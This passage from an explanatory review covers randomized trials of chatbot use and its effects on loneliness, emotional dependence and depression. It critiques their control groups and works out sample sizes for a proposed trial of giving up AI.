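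The British experiment better supports the idea of dependence. Warm chatbots improved mood right after a conversation more than cold ones did, but this advantage faded over the month. Meanwhile, users of warm chatbots became more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Among all participants, 23% came to enjoy the chatbot less but feel sadder when each week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. The pattern resembles the start of a habit, but after four weeks it had not made people measurably more depressed.

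### Time spent and loneliness

News reports often cite an earlier experiment as evidence that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not depression.

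People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so this result has the same weakness as the observational studies. In an article carried by the MIT Media Lab, Fang said the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily has negative consequences.

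The comparisons between conditions look more reliable, but the researchers' first analysis lost some of the benefit of random assignment. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after adjusting for daily time. But voice users averaged 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 minutes for text users. The adjustment therefore compares a typical voice user, at about six minutes a day, with a text user who typed for longer than average for the text group. If lonelier people use the chatbot more, this makes voice look better than it is. A later version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

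Smaller trials with other comparison groups have mostly found that chatbots make little difference to loneliness over a few weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to 10 minutes a day of either Replika or word games for 21 days. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. But only 155 people finished, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, nearly three times the size of the link in the January survey. Halfway through, Replika users had a stronger desire for company and support than word-game players, but the difference was gone by the end.

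In another trial, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or writing a short journal entry, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. Other experiments have found relief right after a conversation. In those described in an article from Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and the results were similar when people repeated the conversations daily for a week.

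### Chatbots as treatment

Trials of chatbots as a treatment for mental health problems have found benefits. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for this purpose. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either get access to Therabot or join a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

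ChatGPT did about as well as a therapy app in a small trial. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with the app over three weeks, nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or no chatbot. Unlike the Therabot trial, this one did not require participants to have symptoms, and it excluded people in psychiatric treatment.

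Relative to controls, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points in the app group and 2.5 points in the ChatGPT group. The controls' scores rose by about 0.6 points, so the ChatGPT group's scores fell by about 1.8 from where they started. The researchers had not planned to compare ChatGPT with no chatbot. A second depression scale, which also measures how far symptoms interfere with daily life, showed a much smaller, nonsignificant difference (0.12 SD, compared with 0.44 SD on the PHQ-9).

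Only 36 people in the ChatGPT group and 28 controls answered the final survey. The confidence interval for ChatGPT's benefit runs from about 0.3 to 4.6 points, so the true effect could be trivial or larger than that of many treatments. The trial recruited participants through advertisements, emails and a mental health app, and they generally had favorable attitudes toward AI therapy. This may explain part of the contrast with the French experiment, where personal conversations made people feel worse. Someone looking for help may get more out of such a conversation than someone who has one only because a survey company asked them to. The difference may also be partly due to chance in the smaller trial, since the French experiment was more than 80 times as large.

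### What the control groups allow one to conclude

The contrast also depends on what each control group did.

| Control group | Used by | What can contribute to a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One day without AI | Zhao and colleagues | Going without AI, a larger payment and expectations |
| Usual behavior | Fréget and colleagues | The chatbot, a daily routine of discussing personal matters and expectations |
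| Another daily activity | Guingrich and Graziano | The chatbot, or any effect of the word games |
| A different chatbot or topic | Fang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues | The design or topic, but not chatbot use as such |
| Waiting list or no chatbot | Heinz and colleagues, Kuta and colleagues | The chatbot, hope of improvement, and disappointment or delayed self-help among controls |

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list suits practical questions, such as whether a clinic should offer the chatbot to people who would otherwise get nothing. But it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of finally getting some help. Comparing Therabot with an equally appealing app that contained no therapy would come closer to separating the two.

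Even if a chatbot treatment were proven to work, we would learn little about everyday use, because most everyday use has nothing to do with treatment. Suppose one in every 20 daily users used ChatGPT as the participants did in Kuta and colleagues' trial, and it lowered their PHQ-9 scores by 2.5 points. The average for all daily users would fall by only 0.125 points. If AI made the other 19 slightly worse, daily users as a group could still have more symptoms than if they had never used it.

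### A trial that would test the January link

None of these experiments measured what everyday AI use does to PHQ-9 scores. The number of people that such a trial would need depends mainly on the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

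| Effect to detect | SD | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The effect that Zhao and colleagues planned for | 0.30 | 170 |
| January link for daily use | 0.16 | 610 |
| January link for use several times a day | 0.13 | 930 |
| Largest harm within the emulated trial's interval | 0.088 | 2,000 |
| Effect of leaving Facebook | 0.06 | 4,400 |

These figures assume that everyone complies and nobody drops out. If the share of people using AI differed by only 70 percentage points between the groups, an effect of 0.16 SD would appear as 0.11 SD, and the trial would need about twice as many people. Adjusting for PHQ-9 scores at the start would roughly offset this increase if first and last scores correlated at about 0.7. If a fifth of participants then dropped out, the trial would need about 800 people per group.

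The participants should be adults who use AI every day, with plenty of people aged 25 to 64, since the link between AI use and depression in the January survey was clearest at those ages. Many should use AI for personal matters, and the payment should be high enough to attract people who would find it hard to stop. Anyone who relies on a chatbot during suicidal crises would need other support before giving it up, or would have to stay out of the trial.

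One group would go without AI for eight weeks, and the other would continue as usual. The main outcome would be the PHQ-9 score in the last week. The questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so an eight-week experiment would keep the first days of adjustment out of the final score, which a two-week experiment could not do. Researchers would block AI on phones as well as computers and collect usage records from both groups to see how much their use differed. Paying both groups equally would rule out payment as an explanation for any difference and might keep dropout more even.

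A third group could keep AI for work but give it up for personal use. If the harm to mood comes from personal conversations with AI, this group should improve about as much as the people who stop completely. If it comes from asking AI instead of colleagues, this group should improve less.

Even this trial would measure only harm that eight weeks without AI can reverse. To study how harm begins, researchers would have to give AI to people who have never used it and follow them for many months. But Zhao and colleagues point out that there are fewer and fewer non-users, and those who remain may be increasingly unusual.

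An experiment could also test reverse causation by treating some people's depression and recording whether they then use AI less, but it would need far more people. Suppose the January correlation of about 0.05 came entirely from symptoms leading people to use AI, and the treatment improved symptoms by 0.5 SD. AI use would then fall by only 0.025 SD, and detecting that would take about 25,000 people per group. Researchers running large trials of depression treatments could still collect usage records at little extra cost, and pooling these records might eventually give a usable estimate.
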